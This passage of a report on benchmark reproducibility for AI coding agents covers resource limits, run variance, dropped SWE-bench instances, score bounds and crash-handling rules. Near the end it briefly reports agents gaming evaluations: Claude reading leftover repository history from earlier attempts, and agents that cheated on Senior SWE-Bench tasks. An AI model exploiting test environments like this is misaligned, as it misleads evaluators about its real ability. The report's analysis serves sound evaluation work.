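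The task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on one another), shows how a memory limit can favour one model over another. Some models begin by installing pandas, scikit-learn and other data science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, so a tight limit favours them. Both approaches work under a generous limit.

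An out-of-memory kill is partly the agent's doing, unlike a missing library in the image. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up applications, scores runs in which the agent caused an out-of-memory kill but excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure.

### The smaller effect on SWE-bench

Anthropic also varied the memory on SWE-bench, running 227 problems ten times each. Scores rose steadily with memory and were 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline amount than at the baseline. The company expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

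The 1.54 points correspond to about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. Anthropic gives no p-value for this difference, but a rough calculation from the run-to-run variation that other researchers have measured on SWE-bench Verified puts its standard error between about 0.5 and 1.2 points, depending on how consistent the model is. The gain would be clear if the standard error were 0.5 points, but could plausibly be chance if it were 1.2. The steady rise across the settings makes a real effect more likely.

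All of this evidence comes from one company testing mostly its own models on its own cluster. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several Claude models but varied in size. It says other companies' models seem to behave similarly, but it hasn't tested them rigorously. For SWE-bench, it doesn't report how many containers crashed at each setting, so the 1.54-point difference could reflect fewer crashes, easier tasks or both.

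### Outside evidence

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division came closest to a replication in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 13 models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. All 13 scored higher without the limits, by 5.6 points on average. The table shows six of the models.

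| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

The gains from removing the limits differ enough between models to affect comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 9.4 points with the limits and by 1.4 without them. GPT-5.3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with the limits and behind it without them, but that reversal could be chance because each score has a margin of error of about four points. The two weakest models in the table gained the least, probably because they could not have solved many of the affected tasks anyway.

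Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, five of which Gupta and colleagues name. Solving five more tasks on a benchmark of 89 raises the solve rate by 5.6 percentage points. The results confirm that resource limits matter, but the team removed both limits together, so the results don't show how much of the effect is due to memory.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and released a corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Eight of the 28 had environment problems such as too little memory, processor power or time. The team raised the tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. In two tasks, only the memory limit changed, and average solve rates rose slightly, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding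 that a little extra memory has little effect on scores, though two tasks are very weak evidence.

Earlier repairs by Z.ai, the company that develops the GLM models, had a larger effect. Its changes to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One change installed a system package whose absence had crashed the agent. Another limited the number of processor cores visible in a task that builds the machine-learning program Caffe. Build tools often start one job for each core they detect, so on a large machine they can start enough jobs to exhaust the container's memory.

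These studies all used Terminal-Bench. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Buchanan and colleagues varied the memory limit on SWE-bench, so Anthropic's short report remains the main evidence for that benchmark.

### Time limits, shared machines and slow APIs

Time limits can affect scores even more than memory limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed had run out of time. With GPT-5.4, the Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the team allowed up to 32 times as much time, which suggests that Terminus-2 scored lower mainly because it was slower.

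A time limit also turns slow infrastructure into failed tasks. Gupta and colleagues describe two ways this happens:

- **Parallel load.** Several agents on one machine share its network connection. Their downloads take longer, which leaves less time for the task itself.
- **API delays.** An agent has to wait for the model's reply at every step. If the service is slow or rejects requests, the waiting and retrying use up the time limit.

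Anthropic has noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its API is slower when traffic is heavy, but has not measured the effect. SWE-bench sets no time limit for the agent, so the effect of these delays depends on the limit each evaluator chooses.

Some runs fail before the agent does any meaningful work. Crashed containers, login errors, interrupted model services and similar problems led Buchanan and colleagues to exclude about 27% of their original runs from their analysis of failures.

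### Why repeated runs differ

Even with identical containers and no crashes, a model rarely gets the same score twice. Models generate each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead an agent to run a different command, read a different file and write a different patch.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on all 500 instances of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models with two scaffolds, each at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, and the standard deviation (how far scores typically fall from their average) was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

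Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely token (a word or part of a word), did not remove the variation. Rounding in the model's calculations can differ slightly depending on the hardware and how the server groups requests. In two runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a Django bug, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. It put its new code in the wrong place and failed after searching the single file, but solved the task after searching the directory.

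The three models had average scores between 16% and 64%, well below today's leading models. The score of a model that solves 97% of Verified can vary less, because the model must solve most tasks nearly every time. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most about 0.8 points. Variation matters more on a small benchmark. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks on a set of 58, or 2.7 points.

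### What more runs can and cannot fix

The uncertainty in a benchmark score also includes *sampling error*, which comes from the choice of tasks. A different set of 500 equally suitable GitHub issues might have been slightly easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how to separate this from run-to-run variation. The two variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the total:

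total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

The total standard error of a score *p* from one run on *N* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). A model that solves 75% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.9 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the model's scores vary by that much, the choice of tasks contributes 1.2 points (√(3.75 − 2.25)), because variances add.

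| Source of error | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Variation between runs | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Both together | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Five times the memory on SWE-bench | 1.5 points higher | 1.5 points higher |

The first three rows are standard errors, which measure random variation that can raise or lower a score. More runs reduce the variation between runs, but only more tasks would reduce the sampling error. The last row is Anthropic's estimate of a shift in one direction. If the evaluator keeps the same memory limit, every run has the same shift, so averaging the runs doesn't remove it.

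Random infrastructure failures lower the average score and make it vary between runs. If 2% of runs crash at random and count as failures, a model that would otherwise solve 75% of the tasks will score about 73.5% on average. Repeating the benchmark and averaging the results reduces the variation, but the expected score remains 73.5%. Running it on several days can average out the effect of one slow afternoon, but not of a service that is slow every day.

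Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, because similar models tend to find the same tasks hard and much of the error cancels. In one SWE-bench Verified experiment that Wang analyses, which compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the remaining error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error between runs. Repeated runs are most useful in comparisons like this.

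Wang's rule of thumb for single runs is that the difference between two similar models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score. At 97% on Verified, that standard error is about 0.8 points, so a lead would need to be about 1.5 points, or seven or eight instances, to be distinguishable from chance. In Vals AI's ranking, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 by three instances, well below that threshold.

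Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with their median run-to-run variation, detecting a true difference of 2 points between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting 1 point takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming both agents work under the same conditions. If one agent had five times as much memory as the other, two equally good models could still score about 1.5 points apart, even after 36 runs of each.

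## How dropping instances changes a reported solve rate

An evaluator who knows that some instances can't pass on their machines must either count them as failures or leave them out. Counting them as failures lowers the solve rate for reasons unrelated to the model. Leaving them out gives a score on only part of the benchmark, and several AI companies have published such scores labeled simply "SWE-bench Verified".

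### Which evaluators dropped instances

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports a score of 54.6% and lists 23 instances, out of 500, that the company omitted because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* also reports scores on a fixed subset of 477. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) lists the same 23 exclusions but in one place gives a slightly broader reason, that the solutions "did not reliably pass", which would cover flaky tests as well as broken containers. A month later, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* reported that OpenAI had fixed its infrastructure and switched to all 500 instances.

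Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic replayed the 500 reference patches, and 489 passed. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints the company's notes, which name the other 11 instances. Anthropic counted those 11 as failures in its main score, to match the official leaderboard, but excluded them from a second score for a setup that makes several attempts and picks the best patch. It stopped excluding instances with the Claude 4 models, whose scores all cover the full 500, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports an average of ten runs on the full set.

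MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, scored its M1 model on 486 instances and named the 14 it excluded. Epoch AI uses 484 and leaves out 16, mostly because they need network access or have library versions that don't match the code. It kept one other instance after repairing its test list.

| Model or evaluator | Instances used | Instances dropped | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts | 489 | 11 | 70.3% |
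| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 489 | 11 | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 23 | 54.6% |
| o3 | 477 | 23 | 69.1% |
| MiniMax-M1 (80K version) | 486 | 14 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 0 | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | 0 | 77.2% |
| Epoch AI, all models | 484 | 16 | varies |

These scores also appear side by side in tables that don't show how many instances each one covers. MiniMax's comparison has a single row for SWE-bench Verified, with M1 scored on 486 instances, o3 on 477 and Claude 4 Opus on 500. A note below the table explains M1's denominator but not the other two.

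Some researchers still drop instances in 2026. *Arctic-SWE*, from October, scores its models on 483 of the 500 instances. *ThunderSync* (2026), another report on training agents from the same month, used the official harness on all 500. It also states that it kept the tasks that need graphics processors or several containers in its separate terminal benchmark, rather than silently excluding them.

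Evaluators who use the official containers no longer seem to need to exclude any instances from Verified. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that adds machine-checked proofs to existing coding tasks, reports that the reference patches for all 500 instances pass in those containers. If a reference patch fails today, the most likely cause is the evaluator's own machines, network rules or image versions.

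### From a subset score to a full-set score

Suppose a benchmark has *N* instances and an evaluator drops *d* of them. The model solves a share *p* of the instances that remain, and would solve a share *q* of the dropped ones if it could attempt them in a working environment. It would then solve (*N* − *d*)*p* + *dq* instances in total. Dividing by *N* gives

full-set score = *p* + (*d*/*N*)(*q* − *p*).

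Dropping instances doesn't change the solve rate if the model does as well on the dropped instances as on the rest. Otherwise, the solve rate changes by the difference between the model's rates on the two groups, multiplied by the share of instances dropped. If 23 of 500 instances are dropped, that share is 4.6%, so a model that does 20 points worse on the dropped instances than on the rest scores about 0.9 points higher on the subset than on the full set.

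The evaluator usually doesn't know *q*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. This gives a lower and an upper limit:

*p*(1 − *d*/*N*) ≤ full-set score ≤ *p*(1 − *d*/*N*) + *d*/*N*.

GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the 477 instances that remained after 23 were dropped. Counting the dropped instances as failures gives a lower limit of 52.1% (54.6% × 477/500), which OpenAI reported beside the 54.6%. If the model had solved all 23, its score would have been 56.7%.

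| Model | Subset score | If it solved none of the dropped instances | If it solved all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| MiniMax-M1 (80K version) | 56.0% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 63.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts | 70.3% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

The range of possible full-set scores is always *d*/*N* wide, but the subset score moves towards the top of that range as models improve. If the subset score is *p*, the full-set score can be at most *p* × *d*/*N* lower or (1 − *p*) × *d*/*N* higher. GPT-4.1's full-set score could be up to 2.5 points lower or 2.1 points higher than its subset score. For a model that scores 97% on the same 477 instances, the full-set score could be almost 4.5 points lower but only 0.14 points higher.

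Mixing the two kinds of score can also distort comparisons within one company's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main score works out to 62.3% with the 11 failures included. Comparing this with the 70.3% from the setup with several attempts, which excludes those failures, makes the gain from the extra attempts look like 8.0 points. The gain was 6.6 points when both scores covered the same 489 instances.

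### When the order of two models is undecided

Suppose model A solves 382 of 477 instances (80%) and model B solves 390 of 500 (78%). On all 500 instances, A's score could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81.0%, so the published percentages aren't enough to tell which model is ahead. A would need to solve 8 of the 23 missing instances to tie and 9 (39%) to lead. It solved 80% of the others, so it is probably the better model on this benchmark. It would fall behind only if the missing instances were much harder for it than the rest.

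In August 2025, GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 instances was slightly above Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% on 500, but GPT-5 would have had to solve about 15 of the 23 missing instances (66%) to match Opus 4.1 on all 500. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reported that GPT-5 scored 72.8% at high reasoning effort after OpenAI fixed its infrastructure. R&D World listed this score below Opus 4.1's 74.5%, so the order of the two published figures reversed within six weeks.

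That reversal can't be attributed entirely to the change of denominator. If the two GPT-5 scores came from the same run, the model would have solved about 357 of the 477 instances and only 7 of the other 23, which would make those 23 far harder than average. But OpenAI published the scores at different times and may have run the model again. Given the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs of one model typically differ by about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), which is the size of the drop.

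Near the top of the scale, the limits narrow down a model's rank even less. A new model that solved 463 of 477 instances, or 97%, would score between 92.6% and 97.2% on the full set. That range runs from tenth place to first in the Vals AI ranking, which covers all 500 instances. The model would need to solve 20 of the 23 missing instances to pass DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which is second, and all 23 to pass Claude Opus 5, which is first.

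Two models scored on the same subset are easier to compare. The gap between A and B on the full set is

(1 − *d*/*N*)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + (*d*/*N*)(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>).

If no model can solve the dropped instances, the second term is zero and the models stay in the same order. Including the instances would shrink the gap slightly, for example from 10 points to 9.5 if 23 of 500 were dropped. If the models can solve some of them, the second term can change the gap by at most *d*/*N* in either direction.

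The main result of *Arctic-SWE* holds however its 17 missing instances would have turned out. Training raised a small model's score from 47.4% to 65.0% on the same 483 instances, a gain of 17.6 points, and the gain on all 500 would be between 13.6 and 20.4 points. The report's comparison with a rival method, FrogNano, is much less certain. Its model scored 62.0% before the team improved the training data, and FrogNano scored 61.5%. The 62.0% corresponds to between 59.9% and 63.3% on the full set, so if FrogNano's score covers all 500 instances, either could have scored higher.

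A shared subset can still reverse a very close ranking. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 42 instances that should take a developer one to four hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 42. But Claude finished three instances ahead overall, so it must have solved at least seven instances that DeepSeek's model failed. Dropping four of those seven and nothing else would put DeepSeek's model first. Dropping an arbitrary 23 instances would be very unlikely to reverse the ranking, because on average they would include only about one in 22 of the instances on which the models differ.

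### Why the likely change is much smaller

Epoch AI's exclusions offer the best direct check, because someone else had managed to run the instances it excludes. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 instances on the SWE-bench leaderboard. When Epoch AI removed the 16 instances it leaves out of its own runs from those results, the score fell to 59.8%.

The formula implies that GPT-5 Mini solved about 10 of the 16 instances, roughly the same share as of the other 484. These instances were apparently no harder for it than average in the leaderboard's environments.

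The largest possible shift for Epoch AI's subset is 3.2 points (16/500), which would require a model to solve all 484 instances in the subset and none of the 16 dropped ones. But for 11 of the 16, at least one earlier run on the leaderboard had produced a passing patch, so they are not all impossible. If the other five were impossible and a model solved everything else, it would score 100% on the subset and 99% on the full set, a difference of one point.

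The check covers one model and one list, so it can't show that every exclusion is harmless. But random exclusions would also usually change a score only slightly. If the 23 instances that OpenAI dropped were a random sample, GPT-4.1's full-set score would typically differ from its subset score by about half a point. The standard deviation of the difference is roughly √(*dp*(1 − *p*))/*N*, or √(23 × 0.546 × 0.454)/500. For a model that scores 97%, it is below 0.2 points. The bounds are several times larger because they cover the extreme cases, in which a model solves every missing instance or none.

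The difference can be much larger if an evaluator drops most of a benchmark. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tried to reproduce the 62.4% that the OpenSWE team had reported for a model on all 500 instances, but measured 44.0% on a subset of 100. With 400 instances missing, the formula allows a full-set score from 8.8% to 88.8%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

A random sample of 100 from the 500 instances would give a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the two scores are 18.4 points apart. Using only 100 instances is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap unless those instances are unusually hard. *OpenThoughts-Agent* also mentions differences in method, since the OpenSWE team had not published its scaffold, and leaves the 62.4% out of its main table.

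### Whether the missing instances are a random sample

Each instance's name includes its repository, which makes it easy to compare the published lists with the make-up of SWE-bench Verified. The third column shows how many instances from each repository a random list of 14 would contain on average.

| Repository | Instances in Verified | Expected in a random 14 | MiniMax's 14 | OpenAI's 23 | Anthropic's 11 |
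|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SymPy | 75 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 1.0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Astropy | 22 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Xarray | 22 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pytest | 19 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pylint | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Requests | 8 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Seaborn and Flask | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

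MiniMax's list of 14 instances is clearly not random. It contains three of the eight Requests instances but only one of the 231 from Django. A random list of that length would include so few Django instances about once in 500 draws. The pattern fits the reasons reference patches fail, such as tests in Requests and Sphinx that contact an outside server.

The exclusions barely change the mix of projects. Django makes up 46.2% of the full set and 47.3% of MiniMax's 486 instances, while Sphinx falls from 8.8% to 8.2%. A model that was unusually weak on Sphinx would gain very little from the exclusions. The score would move noticeably only if the excluded instances were much harder or easier than the others, and the repository counts don't measure difficulty.

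The three lists also differ from one another. Together they contain 33 different instances, but only four appear on all three: `astropy-8707`, `astropy-8872`, `django-10097` and `matplotlib-20488`. The first two are among the three Astropy instances that Chen, Ma and Jiang found to be faulty for every agent they examined. Seven more instances appear on two lists, and the remaining 22 on only one. For example, OpenAI dropped seven Matplotlib instances, and MiniMax and Anthropic both kept six of them.

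Some of the disagreement may be due to timing or to how strictly each company checked for flaky tests. OpenAI's list includes `sphinx-10466`, the one instance on which Ding and colleagues later got mixed results from identical patches. But 22 of 33 is a large share, which suggests that most of these instances had a problem with one company's setup rather than with the benchmark.

### Choosing exclusions before or after the runs

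An evaluator can choose which instances to exclude by replaying the reference patches before it tests any model. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* describes its 477 instances as a fixed subset that the company validated on its own infrastructure. No model's results affect a list made this way, so the evaluator can't tailor it to favour one.

The alternative is to look through a model's failures and remove those that seem to be the environment's fault. For permanently broken containers, this gives the same list, because no model passes those instances. For flaky tests and crashes, the list can differ, because the evaluator sees them only when they hurt the model.

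To illustrate the bias, suppose a model writes correct patches for half of the instances in a 500-instance benchmark. Twenty instances are flaky, and a correct patch passes on these only half the time. The model therefore solves 240 of the 480 reliable instances and, on average, 5 of the 20 flaky ones.

| Treatment of the flaky instances | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 20 | 245 of 500 | 49.0% |
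| Drop all 20 before testing | 240 of 480 | 50.0% |
| Drop only the 15 that the model failed | 245 of 485 | 50.5% |

Only the list chosen in advance gives the true solve rate of 50%. The list based on the model's failures removes ten wrong patches and five correct ones that failed by chance, but keeps the five patches that passed by chance.

Dropping failed instances affects rankings more when scores are near the ceiling, because a few instances account for much of the difference between models. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 instances in the Vals AI ranking. If an evaluator attributed five of those failures to containers and dropped them, the score would rise from 97.0% to 98.0% (485 of 495). That rise exceeds the gap between first and third place. The evaluator would need to inspect the other models' failures in the same way, and each model would then have its own denominator.

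A fixed exclusion list also makes scores hard to compare once it is dropped. OpenAI excluded the same 23 instances from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, so its models' scores were comparable with one another. When it added the instances back, GPT-5 had two scores, and the difference between them could look like a decline in the model.

Researchers can also repair faults before deciding which tasks to exclude. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* did this after 23 of its 50 reference patches failed. The study corrected two faults in how its evaluator read test results and used the reference patches to confirm the repairs. It then removed every Django and SymPy task, which the evaluator still couldn't run, and one task that needed the network. Fifteen replacement tasks brought the pool to 55.

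These choices didn't depend on how any model had performed, so they are fair to the agents in that study. But the new pool lacks Django, which supplies 37% of the original SWE-bench, and contains replacements for a fifth or more of its tasks, so a solve rate on it measures something different from a SWE-bench score. The bounds above also don't apply, because they assume the evaluator only removed instances.

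### Crashed and lost runs

Permanently excluding an instance removes it from every model's evaluation, whereas a crash affects a single run, and the same instance may work an hour later. The evaluator can count the crashed run as a failure, drop it or retry it.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which presents an agent built on freely downloadable models, takes the first approach. The agent solved 374 of the 500 instances in SWE-bench Verified, or 74.8%. Five of the 126 unsolved instances had no saved record of the agent's work or no grading report. Dropping those five would have raised the score to 75.6% (374 of 495), and solving all five on a second try would have raised it to 75.8%. The choice changes the score by at most one percentage point here, which is still more than the gap between the first and third models in the Vals AI ranking.

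The right way to treat crashed runs depends on why they crashed. Suppose 20 of 500 runs crash and the model solves 360 of the other 480. If the 20 instances are typical, the model would solve 75% of them in a working container. If they are harder, it might solve only 25%.

| Treatment of the 20 crashed runs | Score if the instances are typical | Score if they are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 72.0% | 72.0% |
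| Drop | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Retry until each run finishes | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Retrying is correct in both columns if something outside the agent caused the crash, such as a lost connection or a machine restart. Dropping gives the right score only if the crashed instances were typical. This is often doubtful, because instances with long test suites and large libraries strain a container more and may also be harder to solve.

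Retrying a crashed run is too generous when the agent caused the crash. An agent might run out of memory in half of its attempts by loading a huge file, then succeed when it happens to choose a method that uses less memory. If the evaluator repeats every crashed run until one finishes, only the attempts that use less memory count. Anthropic's observation that most of its crashed Terminal-Bench runs would have failed anyway also suggests that retrying is too generous. It is fairer to count a crash the agent caused as a failure, provided that the memory limit was a stated condition of the test.

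The timing of the crash also matters. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which tries to separate model failures from harness failures, counts a Terminal-Bench run as a success if the tests pass, even if the software reports an abnormal exit afterwards. It doesn't count a run with such an exit as clean. Recording the two separately lets the correct solution count while keeping the fault visible.

With several runs per instance, an evaluator can drop a crashed run and keep the instance. If one of four attempts is lost, the average of the other three still gives a score for that instance, and the denominator stays at 500. Some studies count lost attempts as failures instead. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) does so for every missing or unscored attempt, with up to three attempts scheduled at each of 3,000 tasks. This rule lowers the single-attempt score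 whenever a lost attempt would have succeeded. It has less effect on the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, because a lost attempt changes that result only if the other two failed.

A practical advantage of counting all lost runs as failures is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide what was to blame for each one. Crashes can then make the reported solve rate too low but not too high, which gives a company with unreliable machines a reason to repair them before publishing.

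### The case for and against excluding instances

The argument for excluding instances whose reference patch fails is that a correct patch and an empty one would both score zero. Including these instances also caps every score, so a perfect model on OpenAI's old infrastructure would have appeared to solve 95.4% of the benchmark. When the faults are local, counting them as failures also penalises a model for problems with its developer's machines. This lowers GPT-4.1's score by 2.5 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.4, because OpenAI had 23 failing instances and Anthropic had 11.

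The main objection to dropping instances is that most of the ones these companies dropped were impossible only on particular machines. Evaluators who drop different instances are running slightly different benchmarks under the same name, and the evaluator who benefits from a higher score usually chooses what to drop. Evaluators also have less reason to find the fault if they can exclude the instance. OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually ran all 500 instances, so at least some of the earlier exclusions were avoidable.

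The objection is stronger in 2026 than it was in early 2025 because the official containers now pass every reference patch on Verified. Dropping an instance for everyone still makes sense when the benchmark is at fault. When the fault is in one company's setup, repairing the environment is better than dropping the instance or scoring it as zero. Until the repair is done, the lower limit from the formula is a score that the exclusions can't have inflated. OpenAI printed that figure for GPT-4.1, but for GPT-5 it gave only the 74.9% and the list of missing instances, so readers had to calculate the lower limit of 71.5% themselves.

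## What a reproducible comparison has to fix and publish

A reader can compare two solve rates if the models worked on the same instances under the same conditions, or if the evaluators published enough detail to judge how much the differences matter. Most of the necessary steps take little effort.

| What to fix or publish | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Image digests, with the images kept in a registry | One image name refers to different libraries | About 30 GiB of storage for Verified |
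| Harness version and dataset revision | A new parser or test list changes verdicts | Almost none |
| A reference replay and an empty-patch run on the evaluation machines | Instances that nobody can pass, or that pass without a fix | About six container-hours for one round on Verified |
| Repeated control runs | Flaky tests decide verdicts by chance | The same again for each round |
| Guaranteed and maximum resources | Containers die during brief spikes | Spare memory on every machine |
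| Network policy for each phase | Agents look up the fix, or tests fail offline | Controlled downloads |
| A crash rule, set in advance | Evaluators retry or drop runs when it helps the score | Less freedom to handle unexpected faults |
| Names of excluded instances | Scores cover different instances without readers knowing | None |
| Subset and full-set scores | A smaller denominator hides failures | None |
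| Results per instance | Readers can compare only totals | Storage, and published patches may end up in training data |

### Images, harness and test lists

Publishing digests lets others run exactly the same images, as long as a registry still holds them. *SaltBench* (2026), which measures how working methods affect AI-written software, lists the digests of its SWE-bench images in a file. Its script checks the task material and the grading program against recorded hashes and does not run if they differ. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, also refers to its images by digest.

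To test what can happen without pinned images, Ding and colleagues repeated their 1,929 archived SWE-bench Verified evaluations in newly rebuilt images. The majority verdict changed in 16 of them (0.83%). Eight of the changes came with differences in pytest or in how much of the test suite finished, but the team did not isolate the cause. If all 16 had changed in the same direction, the overall pass rate would have moved by 0.83 percentage points, which is more than the 0.6 points between first and second place in Vals AI's Verified ranking.

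Pinning an image doesn't prevent changes in anything a task downloads later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used pinned images, but its tasks had internet access. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that outside dependencies had changed for nine of the 89 tasks, while Buchanan and colleagues count 12 such tasks.

The dataset needs a version number as much as the harness does. When Ding and colleagues regraded 6,006 archived results from their saved logs, 5,999 verdicts stayed the same. The other seven were all for one Astropy instance, whose list of required tests had changed in the newer copy of the dataset. Moving from the older harness to version 5.0.2 changed no verdicts once the team had adapted the format of the old logs.

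### Control runs before the evaluation

An *empty-patch run* grades the starting code without any fix, so every instance should fail. If one passes, a model could get credit for doing nothing. The image may already contain the fix, for example, or the parser may treat missing results as passes.

Ding and colleagues accepted a SWE-bench Pro instance only if the reference patch passed three times and the empty patch failed three times. SWE-bench's own harness doesn't test empty patches, so an evaluator using it for this check has to submit a harmless change instead, such as a new text file.

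Both controls should run on the evaluation machines shortly before the models do, because a certificate may have expired or a download disappeared since the last check. Reading the tasks is a poor substitute for running the controls. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, cheaper AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had broken because of outside changes, so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions instead.

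The controls take little computing time. Ding and colleagues' 11,574 grading runs on Verified took 68.55 container-hours, or about 21 seconds each. At that rate, three reference runs and three empty runs of all 500 instances would take about 18 container-hours. Their SWE-bench Pro runs averaged 56 seconds, so the same set of runs on the 731 public instances would take about 69 container-hours. These estimates are rough because the samples had a different mix of projects from the full benchmarks.

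Each attempt also needs a fresh container. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the repository history left by earlier attempts. Shared resource limits can instead lower the solve rate. If ten attempts fail because one machine ran out of memory, treating them as ten independent results will underestimate the uncertainty.

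### Resources, network access and crashes

Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of each resource and a higher maximum, chosen so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition. The right multiple may be different for another benchmark, so Anthropic advises publishing it.

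SWE-bench recommends a machine with at least 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores, and fewer than six grading workers on a machine of that size. Five workers would have about 3 GB each on average. These recommendations cover the whole machine, so two evaluators who follow them can still set different per-container limits.

The network policy should cover the agent's run and the grading separately, since blocking the network during grading can make correct patches fail. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds, lets the agent's container connect only to the model. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs Senior SWE-Bench, recommends little or no internet access by default. The Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard now covers only the 88 of 100 tasks on which no agent had successfully cheated, which changed some of the scores first published.

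Evaluators handle crashes in different ways:

- Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to attempts that end in an error or run out of time. It makes an exception when the model's provider blocks a request on safety grounds, and repeats the attempt up to ten times.
- *Claw-SWE-Bench* collects whatever changes the agent has made after an error or timeout and grades them as usual.
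- Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*, a set of instructions for AI agents that convert benchmarks to Harbor's format, tells them to fix the infrastructure and run again, because "a failed run should not be treated as a low score".

The same crashed attempt could therefore count as a failure, a success or nothing at all. Setting the rule in advance stops the evaluator from choosing whichever one suits a model, but under a strict rule a single crash can make a whole study inconclusive. This happened to Ding and colleagues in a follow-up study of 63 Go instances. They had required every control run to pass, and one reference patch crashed in one of its three runs. They suggest running the reference patch repeatedly beforehand, removing flaky instances and reporting how this changed the set.

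### Results per instance

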